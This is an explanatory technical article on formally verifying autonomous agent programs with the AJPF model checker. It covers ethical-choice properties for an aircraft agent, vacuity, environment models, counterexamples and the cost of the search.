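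Believing that nothing is wrong also differs from not believing that something is wrong. Dennis and colleagues write their safety goal as □B¬bad but explain it as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is □¬B bad. In AJPF's language a programmer can write only the second formula directly, because B applies to a plain fact and not to its negation. An agent with failed sensors and no beliefs satisfies □¬B bad. To rule out that agent, the programmer needs to require a positive belief such as checked_clear, which the agent acquires only when it has evidence.

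### "No better option was available"

AJPF's language has no operator for ethics, so Dennis and colleagues made Ethan record what it was doing as beliefs. While it runs, Ethan stores which plans are applicable, which ones it has tried for the current goal, and which principles each plan violates. It also adds the belief concern(φ) whenever the plan it has selected violates principle φ. A few belief rules then derive the rest:

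| Belief | True when |
|---|---|
| untried_plan(P) | P is applicable and the agent has not tried it |
| an_ethic_in(P, L) | P violates at least one principle in the list L |
| untried_plan_not_violates(L) | Some untried plan violates nothing in L |
| others_violate(L) | The agent finds no such plan, so every untried plan violates something in L |

These rules do the work that the formula can't, because they search through all the plans and return a single fact.

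Dennis and colleagues used them on the erratic intruder scenario. With readable names in place of the paper's φ1 to φ4, the principles are right_turn and height (both rank 2), ground (rank 3) and aircraft (rank 4). Here "height" is the rule about staying above 500 feet, and "ground" and "aircraft" mean not hitting those things. The four formulas are:

```
□(B concern(right_turn) ⇒ B others_violate([right_turn, height, ground, aircraft]))
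□(B concern(height)     ⇒ B others_violate([height, ground, aircraft]))
□(B concern(ground)     ⇒ B others_violate([ground, aircraft]))
□(B concern(aircraft)   ⇒ B others_violate([aircraft]))
```

The last property means that whenever the agent has selected a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried risks that too.

In the check, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any of the planner's three plans might work or fail. AJPF explored all these possibilities. Every formula held, and checking each one took 21 to 25 seconds and 54 model states on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory. The paper reports no such check for the brake-failure or low-fuel scenarios and calls the work preliminary.

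### A wrong choice that passes

The left turn violates right_turn, the return to base violates aircraft, and the emergency landing violates height, ground and aircraft. The plan order ranks them in that sequence, from most to least preferred.

Suppose a faulty agent turns left, the intruder follows, and the agent then picks the emergency landing. It now believes concern(height), concern(ground) and concern(aircraft). The only untried plan is the return to base, which violates aircraft. The lists in the height, ground and aircraft formulas all include aircraft, so others_violate is true in each and all three formulas hold. The right_turn formula also holds, because its list contains every principle.

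Under the plan order this choice is wrong, because the landing has a violation at rank 3 and the return has none. Working through the agent's other choices in the same way gives this table:

| Agent's choice | Untried plans | The four formulas | Plan order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn first | Return, landing | All hold | Right |
| Return first | Left turn, landing | Aircraft formula fails | Wrong |
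| Landing first | Left turn, return | Height, ground and aircraft formulas fail | Wrong |
| Return, after the left turn fails | Landing | All hold | Right |
| Landing, after the left turn fails | Return | All hold | Wrong |

The formulas miss the last case because each list includes everything worse than the principle it covers. They therefore allow any number of lesser violations in the chosen plan if the alternative has one serious violation. Together, the four formulas show that the worst violation the chosen plan risks is no worse than the worst violation any untried plan risks. They don't distinguish between plans that tie on their worst violation.

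The low-fuel scenario has the same kind of tie, between the power lines and the empty road, and either choice would satisfy formulas like those from 2013. Such formulas would be enough for the brake failure, where the three routes have different worst ranks.

The height formula is also too strict because its list leaves out right_turn, which the policy ranks equally with height. An agent that broke the 500-foot rule when its only alternative broke the turn-right rule would wrongly fail the check. No pair of plans in this scenario causes this error, and adding right_turn to the list would remove it.

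A fifth formula catches the faulty agent, using only the existing belief rules:

□((B concern(ground) ∧ B concern(aircraft)) ⇒ B others_violate([ground]))

The formula means that if the chosen plan risks hitting both an aircraft and something on the ground, every untried plan must also risk hitting something on the ground. When the faulty agent picks the landing, the return is untried and doesn't risk hitting anything on the ground, so the formula fails and AJPF would report that run as a counterexample. The correct agent passes because it picks the landing only after the return has failed. The condition has to mention aircraft because the formula would otherwise reject an agent that sensibly risked hitting something on the ground when its only alternative risked hitting an aircraft.

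If each principle has its own rank, covering every possible tie like this takes one formula for each non-empty combination of principles that a plan might violate. That is 15 formulas for four principles and 1,023 for ten. Where principles share a rank, as right_turn and height do, the rules would also have to count violations.

It is simpler to put the whole plan order into a belief rule and check one formula:

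□¬B better_plan_untried

The rule makes better_plan_untried true when some untried plan is better than the selected one under the plan order. Dennis notes that Gwendolen can compare numbers in a plan's guard but can't do arithmetic there, so Ethan would probably have to store each plan's count at each rank as a belief. The rule should also be separate from Ethan's own code for comparing plans, because a mistake in shared code would make Ethan choose the wrong plan and also make the check miss the error.

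Dennis and colleagues accurately present the four formulas as showing that the other available plans all violated something at least as severe. They add that "further similar properties" could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but they don't print any. By the end of that section, they write that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". Later descriptions also go beyond the printed formulas. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher wrote that the agent chose a violating plan "only because all the other available options were worse", and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the verified property as choosing the least-worst option. The prototype chose correctly in the scenario, but an agent that chose wrongly after the left turn would have passed the same four checks.

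### Formulas that hold emptily

A formula of the form "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. The standard example, given in *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, is that the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in a system that never sends a request. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994. The general term is now vacuity, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains as a property having a part that does not affect whether the system satisfies the property.

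All four formulas from 2013 could hold vacuously. If the left turn had always succeeded in the verification environment, the agent would never have selected a plan that violated height, ground or aircraft, and those three formulas would have held without testing anything. This is why it mattered that plans could fail. A misspelt name has the same effect. If the formula contains concern(aircarft), the agent never has that belief, so the formula always passes.

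There is a simple test for this. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes building a new formula that asserts the condition never happens. For the aircraft formula, that is

□¬B concern(aircraft)

This formula ought to fail, with a counterexample in which the agent selects such a plan. If it passes, the agent never selects such a plan, and the original formula is vacuously true. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks have become a standard step in commercial model checkers. A programmer using AJPF can run one by hand, as an extra property, but the 2013 paper doesn't report any.

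An agent that does nothing also passes all four formulas. If the right turn failed and the agent simply carried on towards the intruder, it would never select an annotated plan, so it would never believe any concern(φ). The same would happen if the planner returned no plans. Carrying on has consequences too, but it isn't a plan, so nobody has labelled it. A companion formula can require the agent to act:

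□(B intruder_ahead ⇒ ◇(¬B intruder_ahead ∨ B already_tried(return_to_base)))

Whenever the agent believes an intruder is ahead, it must eventually either stop believing this or try returning to base. The correct agent satisfies this requirement because it either evades the intruder or works through its plans until it reaches the one for returning to base.

Belief rules can also hide emptiness where the simple test won't find it. The belief others_violate(L) is true when no untried plan avoids L, so it is also true when there are no untried plans. The emergency landing is the only plan that violates height or ground, and the correct agent picks it last, when nothing else is left. On the correct agent, the height and ground formulas therefore never compare the landing with an alternative. Their conditions do become true, so the simple test raises no alarm. A better test replaces the list with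 an empty one:

□(B concern(ground) ⇒ B others_violate([]))

No plan can violate a principle in an empty list, so the formula now holds only if the agent had no untried plans whenever it selected a plan that violated ground. On the correct agent, the ground and height versions should pass, which shows that there were no untried plans for the original formulas to compare. The right_turn and aircraft versions should fail, because untried plans remained when the agent turned left and when it returned to base. The original right_turn and aircraft formulas therefore did compare plans.

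The empty list would also reveal a fault in Ethan's record-keeping. If Ethan stopped recording which plans were applicable, the rules would find no untried plans, and all four formulas would pass for any agent. A missing record of what an untried plan violates is less dangerous, because the rules then treat that plan as harmless and the formula fails, prompting someone to investigate.

AJPF can miss a condition that holds only between two of its checks. Dennis explains that AJPF by default records a new state each time the agent advances its reasoning cycle, but a user can switch this off to get a smaller model. AJPF then checks the property less often. This affects the ID operator most, because an action may enter an intention and leave it again between two checks. A formula such as □(ID emergency_land ⇒ ...) could then pass because AJPF never recorded the moment when the agent intended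 to land.

### "Eventually" has no deadline

The operator ◇ sets no time limit, so the companion formula above would also hold for an agent that kept flying towards the intruder for an hour before trying to return to base, if the two aircraft could somehow stay on the same course that long. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example property that a robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location", which allows any finite number of detours. AJPF's moments are program states and have no fixed length.

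Some logics put time limits on the operators. The 2016 paper on cyber-physical systems uses the example

□[0,5](req ⇒ ◇[0,10] ack)

which means that any request made between times 0 and 5 must get an acknowledgement within 10 time units. AJPF's language has no such intervals, but a programmer can sometimes use an event as the deadline. For the toy aircraft, this could be

□(B fuel_low ⇒ (¬B fuel_out U B landed))

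Once the agent believes fuel is low, it must believe it has landed before it believes the tanks are empty. This is equivalent to the earlier □(B fuel_low ⇒ ◇B landed) if the verification environment never sends the percept fuel_out, and stronger if it can. If the environment can send fuel_out at any moment, the new formula fails for every agent, because the tanks might run dry right after the low-fuel warning. So the programmer has to decide how many reasoning cycles the remaining fuel lasts, and the result of the check depends on that number.

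### Beliefs added only for the check

Dennis and colleagues point out a weakness in their own method. Ethan records plans and violations only for verification, but the records are ordinary beliefs, which can affect what an agent does. Under the rules in the Gwendolen manual, when a plan adds a belief, the agent also creates a new intention to deal with the change and wakes any suspended intention that was waiting for that belief. If the agent has no plan for responding to the belief, it discards the new intention, but only after some reasoning. Ethan adds its records from inside the reasoning cycle, so it may avoid some of these effects. Even then, a careless programmer could write a plan whose guard mentions concern(aircraft), and the agent's behaviour would depend on the record.

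An engineer can look for this by searching the program for the added names. If no trigger, guard or waiting step uses them, the records can affect only the timing of the agent's reasoning. Leaving the records in the finished aircraft means it carries code that has no purpose in flight, but removing them means the program that flies is no longer exactly the one AJPF checked, which gives up part of the advantage of program model checking.

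Some properties avoid the problem by using only actions. The faulty agent carries out the emergency landing before the return to base, and a formula using release rules this out:

A return_to_base R ¬A emergency_land

The agent must not make the emergency landing before it takes the action of returning to base, and if it never returns, it must never make the emergency landing. The formula needs no added beliefs, so an engineer could check it with Ethan's records switched on and then off, and investigate any difference in the results. But it names two particular plans, covers only their first use, and requires someone to have already decided which of the two is better. A property that covers whatever plans the planner returns still needs the extra beliefs or a richer property language. Dennis and colleagues considered extending AJPF's language outside the scope of their 2013 work, and the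 language in the 2024 manual still has no operator for ethics.

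## Modelling the sensors, the planner and the world for the check

An agent program reacts to information, so a model checker can't test it unless something supplies that information. If the toy aircraft never received a percept, it would circle forever, and AJPF would never reach the two plans that land it. In flight, percepts come from sensors, control software and other agents. Java PathFinder can run only Java, but engineers write much of that software in other languages. The satellite controllers in the 2018 paper by Dennis and colleagues run in MATLAB, for example. Somebody therefore has to write a verification environment in Java to replace these sources of percepts.

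That environment also produces most of the branching. Dennis points out that BDI languages generally contain no randomness, so an agent that gets the same percepts at the same points does the same thing. Runs differ only when agents take turns in a different order or receive different percepts or messages. A check therefore covers only the situations that the environment can create.

### A closed world or a stream of percepts

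One option is a closed world, a small simulation in Java in which the agent's actions have effects. Dennis's example has two cars on a motorway, each accelerating until it perceives that it has reached the speed limit. The cars normally drive in a separate simulator, which AJPF can't search. A simple replacement adds 1 to a car's speed at each step while it accelerates, sends the percept at_speed_limit when the speed reaches 5, and makes the world and the cars take strict turns. This world is deterministic, so the program has only one execution, and model checking it achieves no more than running it once.

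A programmer can add probabilities to a closed world. In another of Dennis's examples, a robot searches a three-by-three grid while a human moves among three of the squares, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. AJPF can export the model to Prism, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates a 35% chance that the robot ever checks the last square. This figure is only as accurate as the three percentages, which Dennis made up for a tutorial.

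The other option is to leave out the model of the world. The environment sends the agent percepts at random, and AJPF follows every outcome of every random choice. The agent's actions, such as moving or braking, don't change its position or speed. Dennis calls this an "unstructured abstraction" in a later keynote paper, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, which has the same title as the 2013 article by Fisher, Dennis and Webster. Her smallest example has one plan for stopping at an obstacle and another for following a path. The environment can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither. If the programmer has put the plans in the wrong order, the fault appears only when both percepts arrive together. She describes such mistakes, which arise when several things happen at once, as typical of what the method finds.

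### Reading the inputs off the program

In their 2018 paper, Dennis and colleagues apply the random method to satellites that must take up positions in a formation. The layer that turns sensor readings into facts is a program, so they could list every fact it might send. It can send the facts that the satellite is close to some position, that some thruster is broken, that some thruster is using a particular fuel line, and that a plan for reaching some position is ready. Other software generates the plan's name, but the agent only passes it on, so the environment could use the same placeholder name every time.

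Whenever the agent acts, the environment picks a new set of percepts at random. An action therefore may or may not have the expected result, and the environment needs no model of thrusters or orbits. Before the check, the team had tested the satellites on a physical rig and in a simulation where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures. AJPF still found cases that the program did not handle, such as a thruster breaking after the agent had already aborted, or a second fault in a repaired thruster. The team added plans for both.

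However, the percepts change only when the agent acts, because Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous. The check therefore leaves out cases such as a thruster breaking while the agent is choosing a plan. They worked out the possible messages by reading the other satellites' programs, which leaves out corrupted messages and messages from unknown senders. They also listed the percepts by hand, and suggest automating this to avoid overlooking an input.

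### Writing assumptions into the formula

Few formulas containing ◇ can hold in such an environment. The satellite might ask for a plan forever and never get one. Dennis and colleagues deal with this by putting assumptions in the formula. In slightly simplified notation, two of them are:

```
PlanningSucceeds      = □(A request_plan(middle) ⇒ ◇B have_plan(middle))
PlanExecutionSucceeds = □(A execute(plan)        ⇒ ◇B in_position(middle))
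```

AJPF then checks

PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)

which means that if requests for plans always succeed and the plans always work, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its place in the middle of the line. The same facts could go into the Java environment, but then a reader would have to study the code to discover them. In the formula they are in plain view.

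In practice the team used both methods. To keep the searches manageable, they also limited which percepts the environment could send, and listed the limits beside the results. These are the main ones, from a 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory:

| What AJPF checked | What the environment could send | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite reaches the middle of the line, if planning and execution succeed | Position and plan, no faults | 33 | 10 s |
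| A satellite holds its position or believes a thruster is broken | Also faults in any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A satellite holds its position despite a fault, if repairs work | Also faults in the x thruster only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A follower reports that it is in place only if it believes so | Position, plan, orders to form or leave a line | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| The leader eventually believes that four satellites are in line, if all respond | Four "in position" messages | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
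| The leader never gives one satellite two positions | The same messages | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The leader gets the satellites from a square into a line, if all respond | The same messages | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Some of these searches took over an hour even though the satellite agent is fairly small, and search time grows quickly with every extra percept. The fault-recovery result covers only the x thruster, because the formula with assumptions for all three thrusters was too large for AJPF to process in a reasonable time.

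That recovery result also has a weak assumption in it. As well as requiring repairs to work, the formula assumes

□(B broken(x) ⇒ □¬B aborted(thruster_failure))

The assumption that Dennis and colleagues call "no irreparable breaks" is about the agent's own decision to abort, although the name suggests it is about the hardware. If a faulty agent aborted after every break, including ones it could repair, the assumption would be false on each of those runs. The whole formula would then be true on them, and AJPF would report no error. An assumption about the environment should mention only things the agent doesn't control, such as whether the second fuel line works.

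### From the agent's beliefs to the world

The checks so far concern only what the agent believes and does. Reaching a conclusion about the world also requires verifying the other components and combining the results. Dennis and colleagues do this with their rescue robot. AJPF shows that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in all nine squares of the grid. They then assume that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human doesn't move. A separate theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, derives from the AJPF result and these assumptions that the robot finds the human. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the human might never be in the same square at the same time.

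The assumption about the robot's position is too strong for the printed program. As the previous section noted, the robot adds the belief that it is in the next square before it issues the command to move there. Both the belief and the assumption are therefore false during every move, so the theorem does not apply to a real robot running that code. It would probably be enough to assume that the robot arrives before its sensors next report, but somebody would have to redo the proof.

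Their third case study, a cruise control agent, takes its facts about the world from an existing proof. Loos and colleagues had used another theorem prover, KeYmaera, to show that a car will not hit the one in front if it accelerates only when a condition called "safe" holds. AJPF verified that the agent accelerates only when it believes this condition holds. A second version of the agent also changes lanes, and AJPF verified that it moves left or right only when it believes that side is safe. The paper gives no sizes or times for the rescue robot or cruise control checks.

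The combined result depends on somebody calculating "safe" correctly. The condition in the 2018 paper is

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Here x_f and v_f are the position and speed of the following car, and x_l and v_l are those of the leader. A is the greatest acceleration, b and B are the weakest and strongest braking to expect, and ε is the longest reaction time. The left side should give the position where the follower would stop if it accelerated for the whole reaction time and then braked gently. A car that accelerates for a time ε covers εv_f + Aε²/2, so the second bracket should also contain εv_f. At 30 metres per second and a reaction time of one second, the printed condition understates the distance needed by at least 30 metres. This is probably a printing error. AJPF could not have found it even if it were in the working code, because during the check "safe"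 is a percept that may be true or false.

AJPF's language cannot express deadlines, so results that involve timing need another tool. The keynote describes a platoon of vehicles that follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. AJPF showed that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. UppAal, a model checker for timed systems, showed that when the leader's agreement arrives, the vehicle at the joining point has already opened a gap. Together, these results mean that no vehicle starts to join before there is space. But UppAal checked a simplified model of the agent that leaves out how it handles unexpected messages, so the timing result again depends on trusting that a model matches the program.

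### Too much freedom and too little

An environment model over-approximates the real environment if it allows everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. A formula that holds on every run in such a model also holds on every real run, but a counterexample may be a run that could never really happen. A model that leaves out some real possibilities under-approximates the environment, and a formula that holds in it may fail in the real system.

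The toy aircraft can go wrong in both ways. Take the correct program and the badly ordered one, which lands in a field whenever fuel is low, even if the runway is clear. One formula to check is ◇B landed. The other is

□(ID set_down_in_field ⇒ ¬B runway_clear)

meaning that the agent never intends to set down in a field while it believes the runway is clear. (The operator A would be wrong here, because it stays true after the landing, when the runway may well clear.) The results are easy to work out by hand for three environments:

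| Environment | Program | Eventually lands | No field landing while the runway is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any percepts at any step | Correct | Fails | Holds |
| | Badly ordered | Fails | Fails |
| Fuel warning by the third circuit, runway never clear after it | Correct | Holds | Holds |
| | Badly ordered | Holds | Holds |
| Fuel warning by the third circuit, runway may clear at any time | Correct | Holds | Holds |
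| | Badly ordered | Holds | Fails |

In the free environment, both programs fail the first formula because the aircraft may circle forever. To remove this false alarm, a programmer might script a foggy day on which fuel runs low and the runway stays shut. But this also removes the only situation in which the badly ordered program misbehaves. The vacuity test from the previous section wouldn't reveal this problem, because the aircraft does land in the field, so the formula's condition comes true. The last environment gives the right answers, though it relies on a guess that the warning comes within three circuits.

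A misleading pass is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm comes with a run that an engineer can read and dismiss, while a misleading pass provides no run to inspect.

The keynote describes a cruise control agent that receives four percepts: safe, at_speed_limit, driver_brakes and driver_accelerates. Dennis and her collaborators checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. When all four percepts could vary freely, the check explored 4,906 states and took just over 32 minutes. They then built an environment in which the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which reduced the check to 1,677 states and under eight and a half minutes.

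The original agent could overrule a driver who tried to accelerate dangerously. When the researchers removed this safeguard, the property failed in the free environment but still held in the restricted one, which assumed that drivers never do anything dangerous. They found that this assumption was broken in a motorway simulation, using a monitor that compares events with the assumptions as the agent runs.

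It can also be hard to tell which combinations are impossible. For example, Dennis and colleagues note that a faulty sensor could report that a driver is braking and accelerating at the same time, and the agent has to deal with that report even if it is wrong. A model can also contain restrictions that nobody has stated as assumptions about the world. In another example from the keynote, a search rover is supposed to choose the position with the strongest heat signal, whatever the positions are. Dennis points out that AJPF proved this only for the particular positions written into the environment.

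A programmer can check a weaker property instead of restricting the environment. A second robot in the rescue example lifts rubble until its sensors indicate that the human is clear, which might never happen. The researchers therefore checked that if the robot believes there is a human at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

A computer can also work out the assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method for systems that perceive through a neural network. The method takes a model of the rest of the system and a safety property, works backwards from the states where the property fails, and removes the steps that lead there. This leaves the weakest assumption, the loosest condition on the inputs under which the property holds. For the badly ordered aircraft and the formula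 about field landings, the weakest assumption would be that the percepts runway_clear and fuel_low never arrive together. Nothing prevents a runway from clearing when fuel is low, so an engineer who read this assumption would see that the program was wrong.

### The planner and its labels

The check also needs a stand-in for the planner. For the 2013 intruder check, Dennis and colleagues used a hard-coded one that always returns the same three plans with the same annotations. A real planner might return nothing, or a route that becomes more dangerous while the agent is trying something else.

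The most important assumption is that the annotations are correct. Suppose the planner omits the risk of hitting an aircraft from the emergency landing's labels, leaving only height (rank 2) and ground (rank 3). The agent turns left, the intruder follows, and the agent compares the landing with the return to base, which is labelled aircraft (rank 4). It chooses the landing, which is the worse plan because it risks everything the return does and also risks breaking the 500-foot rule and hitting something on the ground.

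All four formulas from 2013 hold on this run. Even better_plan_untried, the single belief rule that covers the whole plan order, would not detect the error. The agent and the formulas both depend on the planner's labels, so when a label is missing, the agent can choose wrongly while the formulas still hold. The 2013 results do not cover wrong labels.

The random method could partly address this by letting the environment attach any combination of the four principles to each plan, which gives 16 possible labels per plan and 4,096 ways to label all three. Passing this check would show that the agent ranks plans correctly whatever labels it receives, which is much more general than a result for a single scripted reply. The formulas would first need the corrections from the previous section.

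Checking the agent with random labels would still not show that the real planner labels its plans correctly, because that depends on the planner's own program. For the search rover, researchers used Event-B, a method for proving properties of software models, to show that every route from the route planner includes the target location. A similar proof for an ethical planner might show that every route crossing a square marked as occupied carries the label for hitting people. The accuracy of the map's markings would still depend on the sensors.

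## How the model checker searches the agent's executions

AJPF takes an agent program, a verification environment (Java code that stands in for the agent's surroundings), and a formula. It checks whether the formula holds on every execution, including those that never end, by searching for an execution on which it fails. If AJPF finishes the search without finding one, the formula holds.

### Looking for a bad execution

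AJPF first negates the formula and turns the result into a small machine that recognises bad executions. Fisher and Dennis illustrate this with a program that sets x to 1, 2, 3 or 4 at random and then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2), so a bad execution is one that satisfies □(x ≠ 2). The machine needs only one state. It stays there while x is not 2 and rejects the execution as soon as x is 2. It rejects all four executions, so the requirement holds.

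This machine is a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. A program with finitely many states can run forever only by repeating states. So if it has a bad execution, it has one that consists of a lead-in followed by a loop containing an accepting state. The model checker only has to look for such loops.

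AJPF advances the automaton step by step while it runs the program, because combining the two into one machine before searching may make that machine huge.

### Two virtual machines

The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, and Java PathFinder runs it on a modified virtual machine that can save its state at a choice, return to it later and try something else. This machine is itself a Java program that runs on an ordinary virtual machine. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, explain how AJPF divides the work between the two. The agent runs on the inner, modified machine. The automaton and the search for loops run on the outer one, which is much faster. A check goes like this:

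1. AJPF lists the basic facts in the formula, such as "the agent believes there will be a collision", and creates an object for each fact on both machines.
2. The agent runs, usually for one whole reasoning cycle. The objects on the inner machine then look up their facts in the agent's data and record whether each is true.
3. Java PathFinder reaches a point where more than one thing could happen, because either of two agents could go next or the environment makes a random choice. It gives the state a number, and the outer machine reads the recorded values and advances the automaton.
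4. Java PathFinder follows one of the branches. If this leads to a state it has already explored, it backtracks to the most recent choice with an untried branch.
5. If AJPF finds a loop with an accepting state in it, it reports the execution as a counterexample.

The outer machine also keeps a map of the numbered states and the steps between them. AJPF may have to go round a loop more than once, with the automaton in a different state each time, and the map lets it do this without running the agent again.

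Random choices in the environment have to come from a short list, because a random decimal number in Java has up to 2⁶⁴ possible values and Java PathFinder couldn't follow a branch for each one.

### A search by hand

Dennis, Fisher and Webster's paper includes an agent for an unmanned aircraft that is small enough to search on paper. It starts with the goal of flying and has three plans, slightly simplified here:

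```
+!fly      : { true }        ← +airborne;
+airborne  : { true }        ← normal, +normalFlight, +direction(straight);
+collision : { B airborne }  ← evade;
```

The only percept is collision, a warning that another aircraft is on a collision course. The formula to check is

□(B collision ⇒ ◇A evade)

which means that whenever the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually takes evasive action.

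Suppose that the environment can send the warning at any time, including before take-off. The warning then stays until the aircraft evades, and no more warnings follow. To keep the list of states short, treat the first two plans as a single step, and assume that the agent deals with a new warning before it does anything else. That leaves six states:

| State | What the agent believes | What it does | Next state |
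|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not airborne, no warning | Takes off, unless a warning arrives first | 2, or 4 if warned |
| 2 | Airborne, no warning | Cruises | 2, or 3 if warned |
| 3 | Airborne, new warning | Evades | 6 |
| 4 | Not airborne, new warning | Finds no plan for the warning, then takes off | 5 |
| 5 | Airborne, old warning | Cruises | 5 |
| 6 | Airborne, has evaded | Cruises | 6 |

The negated formula is ◇(B collision ∧ □¬A evade), meaning that at some point the agent believes there will be a collision and from then on its last action is never evading. The automaton for this has two states, "waiting" and "watching". It starts in waiting and may stay there forever. When the agent believes there will be a collision and its last action was something other than evading, the automaton may also move to watching, and the search tries both possibilities. Watching is the only accepting state,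 and the automaton has no valid move if the agent evades while it is there.

Suppose AJPF first tries the branch with no warning, from state 1 to state 2. State 2 can loop back to itself, but this is harmless because the automaton is only waiting. State 2 can also lead to state 3, where the automaton can start watching. The agent then evades, which leads to state 6. If the automaton started watching, its run ends there, but if it stayed in waiting, state 6 loops harmlessly.

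AJPF has tried everything that can follow state 2, so it backtracks to state 1 and explores the branch where the agent sends the warning before take-off. In state 4 the automaton enters its watching state. The agent then takes off and reaches state 5, where its last action is the command for normal flight, so the automaton stays in its watching state. State 5 leads only to itself, so AJPF has found a loop with an accepting state and reports a counterexample.

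### Reading a counterexample

The counterexample is 1, 4, 5, 5, 5 and so on. The warning arrives while the agent is on the ground, and the agent takes off and cruises forever, believing it is about to hit something.

The agent never performs the missing action in the part that repeats because nothing is left there to trigger the evasion plan. In state 5 the agent believes that it is airborne and that there will be a collision, so the plan's guard is true. But the plan is triggered by the arrival of the warning, which happened in state 4, when the guard was false. Gwendolen keeps a new belief but discards its event if no plan fits, so the event was gone by the time the guard became true.

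The right repair depends on what the engineer thinks went wrong:

- **The environment.** If the real warning system is switched off on the ground, this run could never happen. The engineer can stop the environment from sending the warning before take-off, and should list this as an assumption.
- **The guard.** If the engineer deletes B airborne, the formula will pass, but the aircraft will now attempt an evasive manoeuvre on the runway. The formula doesn't mention where the aircraft is, so it can't detect this.
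- **A missing plan.** The engineer can add a plan that evades as soon as the aircraft is airborne if there is already a warning: `+airborne : { B collision } ← evade, +normalFlight;`. This plan has to go above the existing one for +airborne, because Gwendolen uses the first plan that fits.

The engineer might also suspect the formula and narrow it to □((B collision ∧ B airborne) ⇒ ◇A evade), so that it applies only in flight. The narrower formula would still fail on the same run, because both beliefs are true in state 5. This suggests the fault is in the program or the environment.

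The counterexample also depends on the assumption that the agent deals with the warning first. If the agent took off first, the guard would be true by the time it considered the warning, and it would evade.

Real counterexamples are longer, and the engineer has to work out what the agent believed at each step. Dennis's manual has a section on replaying a counterexample and another, for Gwendolen programmers, called "Why isn't my plan applicable?", which is the question to answer about state 4.

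### What counts as a state

In the table above, a state is a short list of beliefs. In Java PathFinder, a state is a snapshot of the whole Java program, including its memory and the position of each thread. Two snapshots can differ even if the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions are the same. For example, if the interpreter counted its reasoning cycles, every snapshot would be new. When the agent came back to state 5, Java PathFinder would not match it to the earlier snapshot, so the search would never find the loop.

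In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe how AJPF lets the programmer mark variables such as counters, which Java PathFinder then ignores when it compares states. But if the programmer marks a variable that does affect the agent's behaviour, the search will treat two different states as the same and skip one of them. Java PathFinder also compares states using hashes, which are numbers calculated from each state's contents. If it compared only the hashes, two different states could in rare cases look the same.

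The number of states that a check reports also depends on the formula. In the 2011 paper, the researchers checked six formulas on a system in which three agents bid to carry out a task for a manager, and the number of states ranged from 79 to 294. The automaton's state is part of what AJPF searches, so a more complicated formula can add states. AJPF can also stop following an execution once the formula is settled, which for ◇p happens as soon as p is true. The count of 54 states for the erratic intruder in 2013 therefore doesn't mean that the agent can be in 54 different situations.

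### Why each state takes so long

The 2013 checks took roughly 0.4 seconds a state, and the satellite checks in the previous section between 0.15 and 1.2 seconds.

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues had earlier used a different method, which automatically translated agents written in AgentSpeak into either Spin's input language or Java. One of their examples had two robots collecting and burning rubbish on a grid. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the robots in Gwendolen and checked the same formula in AJPF:

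| Method | States | Time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated for Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| AgentSpeak translated into Java, for Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| Gwendolen in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 1.4 seconds |

The two Java results are hard to compare because Java PathFinder became faster between the experiments, but the gap between Spin and the others is too large for that speedup to matter. Spin turns the model into a C program and runs it directly, and each step in the model is small. A step in AJPF usually covers at least one reasoning cycle, in which the interpreter matches triggers, evaluates guards and updates intentions. The inner virtual machine carries out every Java instruction in that cycle, and each of these takes many instructions on the outer machine. AJPF has fewer states than the translated versions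 because each covers more work, but this doesn't make up for the time needed to run them.

### Exporting the model to Spin or Prism

Since running the agent takes most of the time, AJPF can do it once, save the map of numbered states and let a faster model checker do the rest. Dennis, Fisher and Webster did this with a satellite agent that assigns positions to four others. They wrote six formulas, each longer than the last, and checked them both ways:

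| Formula | AJPF alone | AJPF, then Spin | Spin's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 37 s | 7 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| 6 (longest) | Ran out of stack memory | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

Exporting the model to Spin saves almost no time for a single formula, but it helps when there are several because Spin can reuse the model. Checking the first five formulas separately in AJPF took about 80 minutes. The model for the sixth formula contains all the facts needed to check the others, so generating it once and checking all six in Spin should take about 23 minutes. This would suit Ethan, since covering every combination of four separately ranked principles takes 15 formulas. However, AJPF has to explore the whole model when exporting and can't stop early once a formula is settled.

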